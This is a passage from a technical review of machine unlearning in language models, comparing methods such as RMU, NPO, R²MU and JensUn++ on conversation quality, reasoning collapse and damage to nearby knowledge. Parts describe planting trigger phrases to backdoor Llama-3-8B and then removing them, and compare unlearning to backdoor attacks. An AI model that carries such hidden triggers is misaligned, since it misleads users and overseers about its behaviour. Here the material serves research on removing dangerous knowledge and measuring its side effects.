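| Model and forget set | Original | After LLMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, Wikipedia biology | 7.90 | 2.13 × 10⁹ | 10.3 |
| Zephyr, WMDP | 7.90 | 30,300 | 8.49 |
| Llama, Wikipedia biology | 13.6 | 2,870 | 38.6 |
| Llama, WMDP | 13.6 | 25.7 | 16.5 |

Perplexity doesn't match conversation quality well here. The Llama model whose MT-Bench score fell to 5.17 had a perplexity of only 25.7. If the Zephyr model with a perplexity of two billion met the same conditions, it must have scored about as well on MT-Bench or better. Perhaps its predictions were much better in the chat format, or a few passages it predicted very badly dominated the average.

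RMU usually did less harm than LLMU, but not always. After Llama unlearned Wikipedia's biology articles, its accuracy on MMLU's non-biology subjects fell from 64.1% to 54.6% with RMU and to 60.7% with LLMU. Doshi and Stickland warn that scores varied a lot between checkpoints, even with the same settings. They also found that a hundred more training steps on web text usually restored accuracy on the forgotten subjects, but they didn't test whether the ability to hold a conversation recovered too.

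### Cases where it gave none

The original WMDP paper reports earlier MT-Bench scores for Zephyr-7B. RMU lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 57.1% and the MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 7.10, so both tests suggested little damage. Two older methods ranked in opposite order on the two tests. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to differ from the original on the forget set, left MMLU at 51.2% but MT-Bench at 1.43, close to the minimum. SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, left MMLU much lower, at 40.7%, but MT-Bench higher, at 5.48.

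*Unlearning That Lasts* makes a wider comparison. In one experiment, the goal was to remove 100 facts about little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In another, the goal was to remove knowledge of ten famous people from the small model Phi-3-mini.

| Method | MMLU, Llama | Win rate, Llama | MMLU, Phi-3 | Win rate, Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.6 | 0.50 | 63.4 | 0.50 |
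| Gradient ascent | 23.4 | 0.00 | 57.2 | 0.01 |
| GradDiff | 57.5 | 0.22 | 61.6 | 0.42 |
| DPO | 58.5 | 0.42 | 61.9 | 0.20 |
| NPO | 57.6 | 0.27 | 62.8 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 57.7 | 0.10 | 62.6 | 0.47 |
| RMU | 49.6 | 0.37 | not tested | not tested |
| JensUn | 57.7 | 0.48 | 63.2 | 0.52 |

On Llama, SimNPO and JensUn (the method the paper proposes) had the same MMLU score, but SimNPO's replies lost nearly every comparison, while JensUn's did about as well as the original model's. RMU lost ten points on MMLU but still gave better replies than NPO, which lost two. The most extreme case is gradient ascent on Phi-3. The model scored 57.2% on MMLU, only six points below the original, but its replies almost never won and it answered at most 2% of the retain questions correctly.

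Some of these low win rates reflect broken text more than poor instruction following. For example, GradDiff's replies on Llama often repeated a single token. But DPO's replies on Phi-3 might well have passed a test of fluency alone, since they were no more repetitive than the original model's by a measure based on n-gram entropy, yet their win rate was only 0.20.

The results also changed with the task. SimNPO had the second-worst win rate on Llama but came close to the original model's win rate on Phi-3, while DPO did worse on Phi-3 than on Llama. The two experiments differ in model, forget set and retain set, so the cause is unclear. A good conversation score in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe in another.

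*Unlearning That Lasts* also gives a reason why training a model to refuse can harm its other replies. JensUn teaches a fixed answer, "No idea", much as IDK training does, but replaces the usual loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The total size of the gradient with respect to the logits is

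$$2(1-q) \;\;\text{for the usual loss} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q} \;\;\text{for JensUn}$$

Before training, the model hardly ever answers "No idea", so q is small. At q = 0.001, the usual loss has a gradient of 2.00 and JensUn's has one of 0.007. The retain loss penalises differences from the original model, and at the first step there are none, so its gradient is zero. The usual loss therefore changes the model sharply before the retain loss can counteract the change. In the experiment, the win rate of a version trained with the usual loss fell early and never recovered, ending at 0.36 compared with JensUn's 0.48. This evidence is more direct than any for the two suspected causes above, but it applies only to methods that teach a refusal.

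### Instruction following after the removal of planted behaviour

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, used IFEval to test a different kind of unlearning. They planted trigger phrases in about a tenth of the training examples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired them with irrelevant science-fiction answers. They then tried to remove this behavior using a forget set of about 40 planted examples and a retain set, three times as large, of clean instructions and answers. Their method, RapidUn, weights each example by its estimated influence on the others. They compared it with other methods, including LoReUn, which sets weights according to the loss.

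| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Instruction-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| LoReUn | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| RapidUn | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

All three methods made the model worse at following instructions, and gradient ascent did the most harm. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* describes a two-point gap in prompt-level accuracy as 0.67 standard errors, so one standard error is about three points. By that measure, the drop of five or six points in strict prompt-level accuracy is probably real for the three methods as a group, but the one-point gaps between them are too small to distinguish from noise.

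Perplexity on clean prompts, by contrast, improved from 50.5 before unlearning to 45.3 after gradient ascent, so judged by perplexity alone, unlearning would have appeared to improve the model. The experiment removed a recently planted behavior and used small adapters instead of changing all the weights, so it is weak evidence of how much harm comes from removing a field of knowledge. In the twelve-method study, which removed such knowledge, some IFEval losses were much larger.

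### When the model must also forget its reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning, set off by special markers, before they give a final answer. Facts that unlearning was meant to remove can appear in this reasoning as well as in the answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had built from Llama. Accuracy on WMDP's questions fell to 31%, but 19.7% of the written reasoning still contained relevant information, such as hints at the correct option.

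They therefore extended RMU to the reasoning itself. The procedure cuts each forget text into N segments, places the marker that opens the reasoning before each one and has the model continue. It then scrambles the activations for the resulting reasoning r₁ to r_N in the same way as for the forget text. The full method, R²MU, minimises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RMU}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert M_\theta(r_i) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D_{\mathrm{CoT}}}\lVert M_\theta(r) - M_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)\rVert^2$$

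The last term protects reasoning. D_CoT is a set of worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the term keeps the model's activations on them close to the original's. Wang and colleagues tested the method with and without it, on the Llama-based model and on a 14-billion-parameter model based on Qwen. "Reasoning" in this table is average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond:

| Method | Reasoning, 8B | MMLU, 8B | Reasoning, 14B | MMLU, 14B |
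|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.7 | 53.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 49.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
| R²MU without the mathematics data | 0.0 | 45.6 | 16.9 | 68.2 |
| R²MU | 52.6 | 46.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

Without the mathematics data, the smaller model's reasoning score fell to zero. It got nothing right even on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would score 25%, so it must have stopped producing answers that the software could read. The three unlearned 8B models score within a point of one another on MMLU, although their reasoning scores range from 0 to 53. The three 14B models are also within a point of one another on MMLU, while their reasoning scores range from 17 to 63.

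The mathematics data raised the 8B model's MATH-500 score from 0% to 84.2%, compared with 86.0% originally. When Wang and colleagues set β to 0.25 instead of 1, the model scored only 40%. The data also raised the GPQA Diamond score from 0% to 40.4%, so it must have protected something more general than mathematics. Reasoning about forgotten topics leaked in about 1% of cases with or without this data.

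Scrambling a model's reasoning about viruses probably destroys its ability to do algebra because chains of reasoning on any subject share phrases such as "wait" and "so I need to figure out". The forget loss scrambles the activations for those phrases along with the biology, and a retain set of encyclopedia text contains few such phrases. The recovery with worked solutions fits this explanation, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it separately.

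Plain RMU, which doesn't target the reasoning, also lowered the 14B model's score by 17 points, mostly on AIME and MATH-500. NPO reduced the same model's accuracy to zero on all three tests. Unlearning can therefore damage reasoning even when the forget set contains none.

### Reasoning that never ends

Wang and colleagues measured reasoning mainly on mathematics. Later researchers tested how models unlearned with R²MU answer questions about the forgotten topic, mostly using the benchmark from *R-TOFU* (2025), which adds written reasoning to TOFU's questions and answers. In *REDaCT* (2026), Maccoby and Wang found that the reasoning collapsed into incoherent text in 95% to 100% of these models' replies to forget-set questions. In one example, the model repeated "to become" and never wrote the marker that closes its reasoning, so it never gave an answer. A model retrained without the forget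 set would still finish its reasoning.

The damage also extended to questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, where a combined utility score fell from 0.79 to between 0.55 and 0.59. Collapse was less common with other methods, but Maccoby and Wang's rates should be read with care because they cover only replies that leaked nothing. On the smallest forget set, only 15 of gradient ascent's 40 replies leaked nothing, and seven of those collapsed, giving a rate of 47%.

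In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse by measuring how far R²MU had moved the model's predictions from the original's. The shift extended beyond the reasoning to the marker that closes it and the first words of the answer, which helps explain why the model fails to finish. On their 0–1 scale for the quality of replies to forget-set questions, the original model scored about 0.98, while R²MU scored 0.02 or 0.03 on the 8B model and 0.17 to 0.30 on the 14B model.

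They also tested general reasoning after using 230 unsafe examples to remove harmful behaviour from the 8B model. Gradient ascent lowered MMLU accuracy only from 55% to 50%, but accuracy fell from 52% to 22% on BBH and from 37% to 22% on GPQA. MATH-500 accuracy fell much less, from 55% to 48%, so a mathematics test alone would not have shown most of the damage. These scores aren't comparable between papers. Wang and colleagues report 86% on MATH-500 for the same original model, perhaps because they allowed longer answers. The results for R²MU in the same table are less reliable because they are identical for two different forget sets, which looks like a copying error.

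In *CiPO* (2026), Li, Chen and Ding report that R²MU lowered GSM8K accuracy from 62% to between 49% and 57%. They list zero for NPO and for three kinds of refusal training, but those zeros may come from the starting model rather than from unlearning. The starting model supplied with R-TOFU had been so badly damaged by fine-tuning that it already scored zero on GSM8K and 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Li, Chen and Ding noticed this and trained a replacement without the damage, which they say they used throughout. Yet the models they list at zero have MMLU scores within half a point of the supplied model's, and Yan and colleagues found no loss as severe when they ran gradient ascent and a form of refusal training on R-TOFU.

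The problem also appears in models that handle images. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that every method that updated the weights reduced reasoning ability, and that R²MU often left models repeating "wait" or "thinking".

All these papers propose rivals to R²MU, and their authors may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did. Wang and colleagues themselves say the extra terms make it harder to tune. Still, several independent studies found the collapse. It doesn't contradict the original results, because worked solutions in the retain data can preserve a model's mathematical ability while its reasoning about the forgotten topic collapses.

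The proposed remedies give the model something coherent to write. Yan and colleagues rewrite the model's reasoning about forgotten topics so that it ends in a natural refusal, and train it on the result. Average reasoning accuracy stayed at 47% or 48%, compared with 48% originally, but the reasoning revealed forgotten facts more often than with R²MU. Li, Chen and Ding train the model to prefer invented reasoning that leads to a false answer, which kept GSM8K accuracy between 56% and 61%. REDaCT checks the reasoning sentence by sentence, cuts it at the first leak and inserts a learned vector that steers the model to a refusal. This caused no collapse on the forget-set questions and little loss of utility, but REDaCT doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge remains in the model.

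### Choosing retain data that resembles the model's work

If a model will hold conversations or solve problems, the obvious precaution is to include conversations and worked solutions in the retain set. The best evidence for this comes from R²MU, where adding one set of worked solutions raised the score from 0% to 53%. The evidence is weaker for ordinary chat. Yao and colleagues found that normal data should match the format of the forget set, but they didn't compare encyclopedia text with conversations on a test such as MT-Bench.

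Retain data in a question-and-answer format isn't enough by itself to preserve instruction following. In the Llama experiment from *Unlearning That Lasts*, the retain questions had names, dates or places as answers, and most methods still made the model's replies to AlpacaEval's open requests much worse. Training on short factual answers may do little to preserve the quality of long ones. The clean instructions in RapidUn's experiment were closer to normal use, but IFEval scores still fell.

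Researchers also disagree about how closely the retain set should resemble the forget set. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, reports that utility drops less when the two are similar in sentence structure. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse for similarity in meaning. When they chose retain examples close to the planted ones, the unweighted version of their method had a worse perplexity on clean prompts (48.5, compared with 45.2 for dissimilar examples) and removed less of the planted behaviour. The two findings are compatible if a retain set works best when it shares the forget set's format but not its subject. Ordinary conversations on unrelated topics would then be a good choice, but they would not protect the model's answers to harmless questions close to the forgotten subject.

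## Ordinary questions that resemble the forgotten material

A harmless question can resemble the forget set in its words, its sentence form or its subject, and an unlearned model may cope with one kind of resemblance and fail on another. The benchmark SUITE, from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tests them separately. Suppose a model has unlearned the *Challenger* disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart soon after liftoff in January 1986. It should still be able to answer these questions:

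- "In the word Challenger, what is the first letter to make a second appearance?" The question shares a word with the forget set, but the answer (L) has nothing to do with spaceflight.
- "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" The form matches a forget-set question about how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart.
- "In what year did Space Shuttle Challenger perform its first flight?" The subject is the same shuttle, but the flight took place in 1983 and is no part of the disaster.

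The last question also contains the word "Challenger", so a wrong answer to it could come from the word as well as the subject.

### What SUITE found

SUITE covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, the researchers chose 25 facts for the model to forget. They ask about each fact directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking which event it belongs to) and indirectly (without naming the event). They also reword every question several times. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any version of the question.

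Harmless questions on related subjects are sorted into sixteen tiers by how close they are to the forgotten subject. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 contains other facts about the same shuttle, nearby tiers cover subjects such as the shuttle Columbia, and distant tiers cover other accidents and space missions. Half of the questions in tiers 0 to 10 are used for training. The other half and all of tiers 11 to 15 are used for testing. Separate sets of questions cover words shared with the forgotten material, shared sentence form, and general knowledge, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

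To see what a cruder benchmark would miss, the researchers also built a simpler training set, modelled on the history questions in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Its forget questions are all direct, and its retain questions all come from tiers 1 to 5. They used it to remove knowledge of the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with six methods, then tested the models with SUITE. One of the methods, PDU, treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. The paper's own method is JensUn++.

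| Method | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate | General knowledge | Same sentence form | Shared words | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0 | – | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 | 36.0 |
| GradDiff | 56.8 | 0.38 | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 13.6 |
| NPO | 56.7 | 0.41 | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 | 20.8 |
| PDU | 57.3 | 0.39 | 87 | 20 | 64 | 12 | 24.0 |
| RMU | 57.2 | 0.49 | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 | 37.6 |
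| JensUn | 58.3 | 0.46 | 88 | 24 | 64 | 0 | 36.0 |
| JensUn++ | 58.5 | 0.45 | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 | 32.0 |

No method lost more than 1.3 points on MMLU. NPO also kept its general knowledge (85% compared with 86%), but its accuracy on nearby topics fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. A test on reworded training questions, which is how the older benchmark checks retention, would have missed this drop. NPO's accuracy on those questions, from the same five tiers, rose from 27.7% to 76.5%. The model had memorised the answers it was trained on but lost other facts about the same subjects.

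GradDiff did worst on questions with a familiar form, where its score fell from 36% to 6%. Its general knowledge score also dropped by 22 points, so the damage went well beyond questions that resemble the forget set.

RMU answered AlpacaEval's ordinary requests about as well as the original model, and its replies were hardly more repetitive (an n-gram entropy of 734, compared with 752). But when the researchers asked it ten harmless questions containing "Challenger", it answered every one with gibberish. When they wrote the word with a small c, its answers were fluent, though often wrong. The two spellings are different tokens, so RMU was apparently reacting to the token rather than its meaning. This probably also explains why RMU scored zero on tier 0, where questions tend to name the shuttle, and lost nothing on tiers 1 to 5.

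Unlike RMU, NPO rarely wrote gibberish on the ten questions, but it brought up the disaster unprompted in two answers, and its performance fell much more than RMU's on nearby subjects. The two methods would need different fixes, which an average over all the harmless questions would not show.

Some of these numbers are rough. Tier 0 has only 25 test questions, so each one counts for four percentage points. The win rates come from 100 requests, and the judge compared each pair of replies in both orders. Excluding pairs rated a tie both times, the two verdicts disagreed in 55% of cases, so a gap of a few hundredths between two methods' win rates means little.

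MMLU also missed damage in a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, and here the damage was broad as well as local. After the researchers used NPO to remove all four topics in turn, MMLU fell only from 79.8% to 78.6%, while accuracy fell from 41.7% to 19.9% on tiers 1 to 10 and from 56.4% to 25.6% on the more distant tiers. The win rate was 0.13, and general knowledge fell from 89% to 70%.

### Better training data and JensUn++

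The researchers then repeated the Challenger experiment with SUITE's training questions, which include reversed questions about the forget facts and harmless questions of every kind described above. "Retained" is the average accuracy on all the harmless test questions, and "revealed" is the share of the 25 facts that the model revealed in answer to at least one question.

| Method | Retained, simple data | Retained, SUITE data | Revealed, simple data | Revealed, SUITE data |
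|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1 | 51.1 | 100 | 100 |
| GradDiff | 23.8 | 45.2 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 39.5 | 46.8 | 92 | 36 |
| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 45.7 | 49.1 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 | 4 | 0 |

NPO forgot far more but retained slightly less, so the paper's conclusion that forgetting and retention both improved for every method except RMU isn't quite right. GradDiff recovered the most, but the researchers chose new settings for the new data, and GradDiff's learning rate was ten times lower, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, a method can hardly learn where the forgotten topic ends if its retain set has no examples close to that boundary.

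It is less clear which of the added questions matter. Retention fell from 50.5% to 48.5% when JensUn++ was trained without the questions that have a familiar sentence form, and to 49.5% when it was trained without those that have shared words. The researchers suggest that the shared-word questions add little because tier 0 already contains "Challenger" in a harmless setting.

JensUn's "No idea" refusal often came out as "NoNoNo". JensUn++ uses a refusal close to the model's own. The researchers asked each model questions nobody could answer, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular day, and based the training refusal on its reply. For Llama, the refusal was "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

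In half of the training examples, on average, the refusal comes straight after the question. In the rest, the true answer has already begun, and the model learns to stop and refuse. Without this second kind of example, the model still revealed 48% of the facts when questioned, compared with none under the full method.

Each retain question is also paired with a forget question in the same style, so that style alone can't tell the model when to refuse. Dropping the pairing lowered retention to 48.0%. To correct the imbalance between the two losses at the start of training, JensUn++ multiplies the forget loss by

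$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert + 10^{-5}}$$

where g_r and g_f are the gradients of the retain and forget losses with respect to the logits. While the retain gradient is small, the forget loss counts for little.

After JensUn++ removed all four topics in turn from Llama, the model scored 51.6% on the harmless questions, compared with 53.2% originally, and revealed 3% of the facts. None of its replies to forget questions were gibberish, compared with 77% under JensUn. JensUn++ still causes over-forgetting close to the topic, in the form of needless refusals. When asked what material covered the nose cap of the Challenger orbiter, the model replied that it was unable to verify the information. Removing all four topics at once from Ministral-3-3B, a small Mistral model, lowered tier 0 accuracy from 38.7% to 22.7%.

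### Forget-tokens as accidental triggers

SUITE's ten questions about the word "Challenger" are a small sample, but the weakness also appears in models unlearned to remove hazardous knowledge. According to Dang and colleagues, *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that models unlearned with RMU are fragile when a general-knowledge question contains a forget-token. The test replaces one wrong option in an ordinary MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget set.

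Dang and colleagues ran this perturbed MMLU on Zephyr-7B after nine versions of unlearning. In their sample question, about a damaged facial nerve, the right answer is paralysis of the facial muscles, and one of the wrong answers is replaced with "SARS-CoV-19", an incorrect virus name. If anything, this should make the question easier, because one option is now plainly irrelevant. The original model's accuracy did rise slightly, from 58.4% to 59.8%.

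| Method | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | Perturbed MMLU with random noise augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| RSV (another RMU variant) | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| NPO, KL retain loss | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO, squared-error retain loss | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO, KL retain loss | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
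| DPO, squared-error retain loss | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO, KL retain loss | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| SimNPO, squared-error retain loss | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |

The unlearned models score within about three points of one another on plain MMLU, but from 24.9% to 48.8% when one of the wrong answers is the name of an irrelevant virus. Ruling out the virus and guessing among the other three answers would give a score of about 33%, and three of the nine models scored lower than that. RMU and its variants scored higher on this modified test than NPO, SimNPO and DPO.

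Dang and colleagues explain this by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears, and then does what the attacker wants. Unlearning similarly trains the model, over and over, to respond to words from the forget set with scrambled activations or suppressed answers. The simplest way for the model to satisfy the forget loss is to react to the words themselves. The retain loss defends against this, but only weakly if the retain set seldom contains those words.

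This account would predict RMU's different treatment of "Challenger" and "challenger". Dang and colleagues also found that a larger c, which sets how far RMU pushes the activations, lowered accuracy on perturbed MMLU. In their tests, the two-word phrases most similar in meaning to their source document did more harm than less typical phrases, so a developer might test those first.

### The assumption behind the theory

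The mathematical version of the account starts from an assumption about what a forget-token does to the activations:

$$M_\theta(x') = M_\theta(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\eta I)$$

Here x is a harmless prompt, x′ is the same prompt with a forget-token in it, and ε is small random noise that averages to zero and has the same variance η in every direction. The first theorem, which follows from a linear approximation, is that the model's output also shifts by random noise averaging to zero, and that this shift is larger when η is larger or the later layers amplify small changes more.

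The evidence for this assumption is weak. It consists of a plot of how activations changed at one layer, reduced to the two directions in which the changes varied most. The points form a roughly round cloud centred near zero, but the standard way of making such a plot subtracts the average first, which would centre the cloud on zero whatever the data looked like. A plot of two directions also can't show the shape of noise in thousands of dimensions.

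The assumption also fits poorly with the backdoor explanation. A backdoor produces the same response each time, and RMU trains the model towards one fixed point. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, modelled RMU's activations on forget texts this way, as the fixed vector c·u plus a small error. If a forget-token in a harmless prompt pulls the activations towards that vector, the shift has a preferred direction and does not average to zero.

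Another problem with the theorem is that small noise averaging to zero would, in a linear approximation, lower the model's loss as often as it raised it, so the virus name would help about as often as it hurt. Large noise could ruin accuracy, but the derivation requires small noise. The comparison with a backdoor therefore explains the results better than the theorem does.

### Random noise augmentation

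The proposed remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA), changes only the retain loss. During training, it adds Gaussian noise of variance ν to the original model's activations at one layer on each retain text, and uses the noisy activations as the target for the retain loss. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those a forget-token causes. RNA needs no extra runs of the model.

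A second theorem estimates the chance that RNA cancels or reverses the forget-token's effect on the loss:

$$P \approx \frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\lVert g'\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

where g and g′ are the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations, without and with the forget-token. More added noise raises the probability, but it can never exceed one half, although the paper says that the effect holds "with high probability". If the two noises have equal variance and the two gradients equal length, the formula gives 35%. Even that is slightly too high. The proof combines two independent noises, so the bracket should contain the square root of 1 + (‖g′‖/‖g‖)², and the answer becomes 30%.

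The experiments support RNA more strongly than the theorem does. Accuracy on perturbed MMLU rose for all nine versions, from 24.9% to 56.0% in the best case, while plain MMLU changed by less than a point. Dang and colleagues tried a range of noise levels for each method and reported the one that worked best, so a developer who can't tune the noise level on the same test should expect somewhat smaller gains. When they inserted other phrases from the forget set, RNA raised accuracy by 11 to 30 points for DPO and SimNPO with the squared-error retain loss, but did very little for RMU and its variants.

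RNA also has drawbacks. It raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by up to three points, and models trained with it generally regained the removed knowledge faster under later fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used Wikipedia articles. A model can also do well on perturbed MMLU because it hasn't forgotten much. When Dang and colleagues replaced RNA with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the activations during training, one NPO model scored 58.7% on perturbed MMLU but still answered 51.9% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with 54.4% originally.

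### A hazardous question before a harmless one

A single stray term in a question is a mild test. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used perturbed MMLU and a harder variant that puts a WMDP question before each MMLU question. They scored only the answer to the MMLU question, which is unrelated to the WMDP question, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
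|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU+LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU+LAT | 31.9 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 |

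RMU lowered Zephyr's plain MMLU score by less than two points, but when a WMDP question came before the MMLU question, the same model did barely better than guessing. Of the three unlearned Zephyr models, RMU+LAT had the best plain MMLU score and the worst score on both altered tests, so choosing by plain MMLU would have meant picking the most fragile model. On Qwen, much of RMU's damage was already visible in the plain MMLU score.

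The affected questions can be as ordinary as which pigment makes plants green. The RMU model answered chlorophyll when given the question alone, but wrote "This is a saaaa" when the prompt opened with a preface about a safety review that included terms such as "biosecurity".

Ling and colleagues blame the destination of the forget-set activations. The later layers can't make use of RMU's random target, and a harmless prompt that touches on the subject gets pushed towards it too. Their method, also called RA², moves the activations towards places the model uses for normal text. It keeps 5,000 "anchors", representative activations from Wikipedia articles. For each token of a forget text, with activations h at the chosen layer, it minimises

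$$\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\big(1-\cos(h,r_j)\big)$$

The sum runs over the three anchors r_j nearest to h. The weights α_j add up to one and are larger for nearer anchors. The loss falls as h aligns in direction with these anchors. A second term keeps the next layer's activations on retain texts close to the original model's.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from reversing only the sign of the first term, so that it pushes activations away from the anchors. The reversed version forgot about as much biology (29.5%, compared with 29.3%) and did slightly better on MMLU (57.1%, compared with 56.6%). But its accuracy after a WMDP question was 24.0%, compared with 43.0% for the normal version.

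Ling and colleagues also measured the probability of the full text of the correct answer, and had the models write answers to 500 questions from each test. On WMDP questions, the RA² model gave the correct text as high a probability as the original model did, while RMU typically made it about 40 times less likely. The written answers' overlap with the correct text was 28 for the original model, 21 for RA² and 18 for RMU. On perturbed MMLU, RA² had almost no advantage. Both methods made the correct text about a hundred times less likely, and their written answers overlapped with it at least as much as the original model's did. The original model's overlap was only 15 there, so this comparison may be too coarse to show much.

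RA² reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. With RA², Zephyr still lost 14 points after a WMDP question, and Qwen lost 22. Keeping the anchors fixed during training raised Zephyr's score on this test to 49.5%, but the model then answered 41.2% of the hazardous biology questions.

### A fault or a safety margin?

A model that fails close to a dangerous subject may be doing what its developer wants. Someone assembling a weapon is unlikely to ask for the whole recipe, and may instead ask many questions that each look innocent. Li and colleagues set out to remove more than the instructions for a weapon, and some further loss of related knowledge could be acceptable. Some of the evidence does suggest a trade-off. As Ling and colleagues turned the push from attraction to repulsion, models forgot more of the hazardous material and did worse on both altered tests. RNA, which protects harmless questions,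 made the removed knowledge easier to bring back.

That argument applies to questions on closely related subjects, but it doesn't justify failures caused by a shared word or a familiar sentence form. School textbooks explain the colour of leaves, so withholding it would not hinder an attacker. A trigger that depends on a capital letter would also be useless, because an attacker could change the capitalisation.

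A developer can't assume that a model has lost dangerous knowledge just because it does worse on related topics. In SUITE's first experiment, the model unlearned with RMU failed every question in tier 0, but reversed and indirect questions could still draw out all 25 facts about the disaster. The model unlearned with NPO lost 15 points on nearby topics and still revealed 96% of the facts. JensUn++ did the least damage overall, and its model revealed only 4%. The experiment tested historical facts in a small model, so the result may not carry over to virology.

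A model retrained without the forgotten material would help settle which failures count as damage, and something close to one exists for hazardous biology. Ling and colleagues used a public pair of models, one pretrained on data from which its developers had filtered out dual-use biology and one pretrained without that filter. They mapped answer probabilities for 3,000 harmless questions, each following a WMDP question, and RA² lay closest to this pair among the unlearned models. The map was made with t-SNE, which distorts distances, so the ranking is weak evidence. But there is no reason to expect a model that never learned the dangerous material to fail at botany when the prompt mentions biosecurity, so by that standard the failure is a side effect of unlearning.

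A developer who wants a safety margin around the forgotten material can add neighbouring questions to the forget set and train the model to refuse them clearly. A student who gets garbled output such as "This is a saaaa" can't tell what went wrong, but would know to look elsewhere after a refusal. Some cases are hard, such as how a particular virus copies itself, because the same answer could help a medical student or an attacker. Deciding which of these questions the model should stop answering requires judgement about biology and risk, so it shouldn't be left to accidents of training.

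## Using forgotten information when the prompt supplies it

Sometimes the prompt contains the forgotten material. Suppose a woman has a company remove her income records from its chatbot, then later pastes in her tax return and asks for a summary. Or suppose a publisher has a novel removed, and a reader with a licensed copy pastes in a chapter and asks what happens in it. Both users only want the model to read a text they already have, and neither is trying to get around the removal.

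*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) defines contextual utility as a model's ability to use forgotten information when the prompt supplies it. This differs from recall, in which the model answers from its weights. For a question q, its answer a, and a passage c that contains the answer, unlearning should make π_θ(a|q) low but leave π_θ(a|q,c) high.

There is some direct evidence that a retrained reference would pass this test. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had filtered out texts about dual-use biology. They had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts from WMDP's biology forget set. The filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the abstract.

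### Questions with and without the passage

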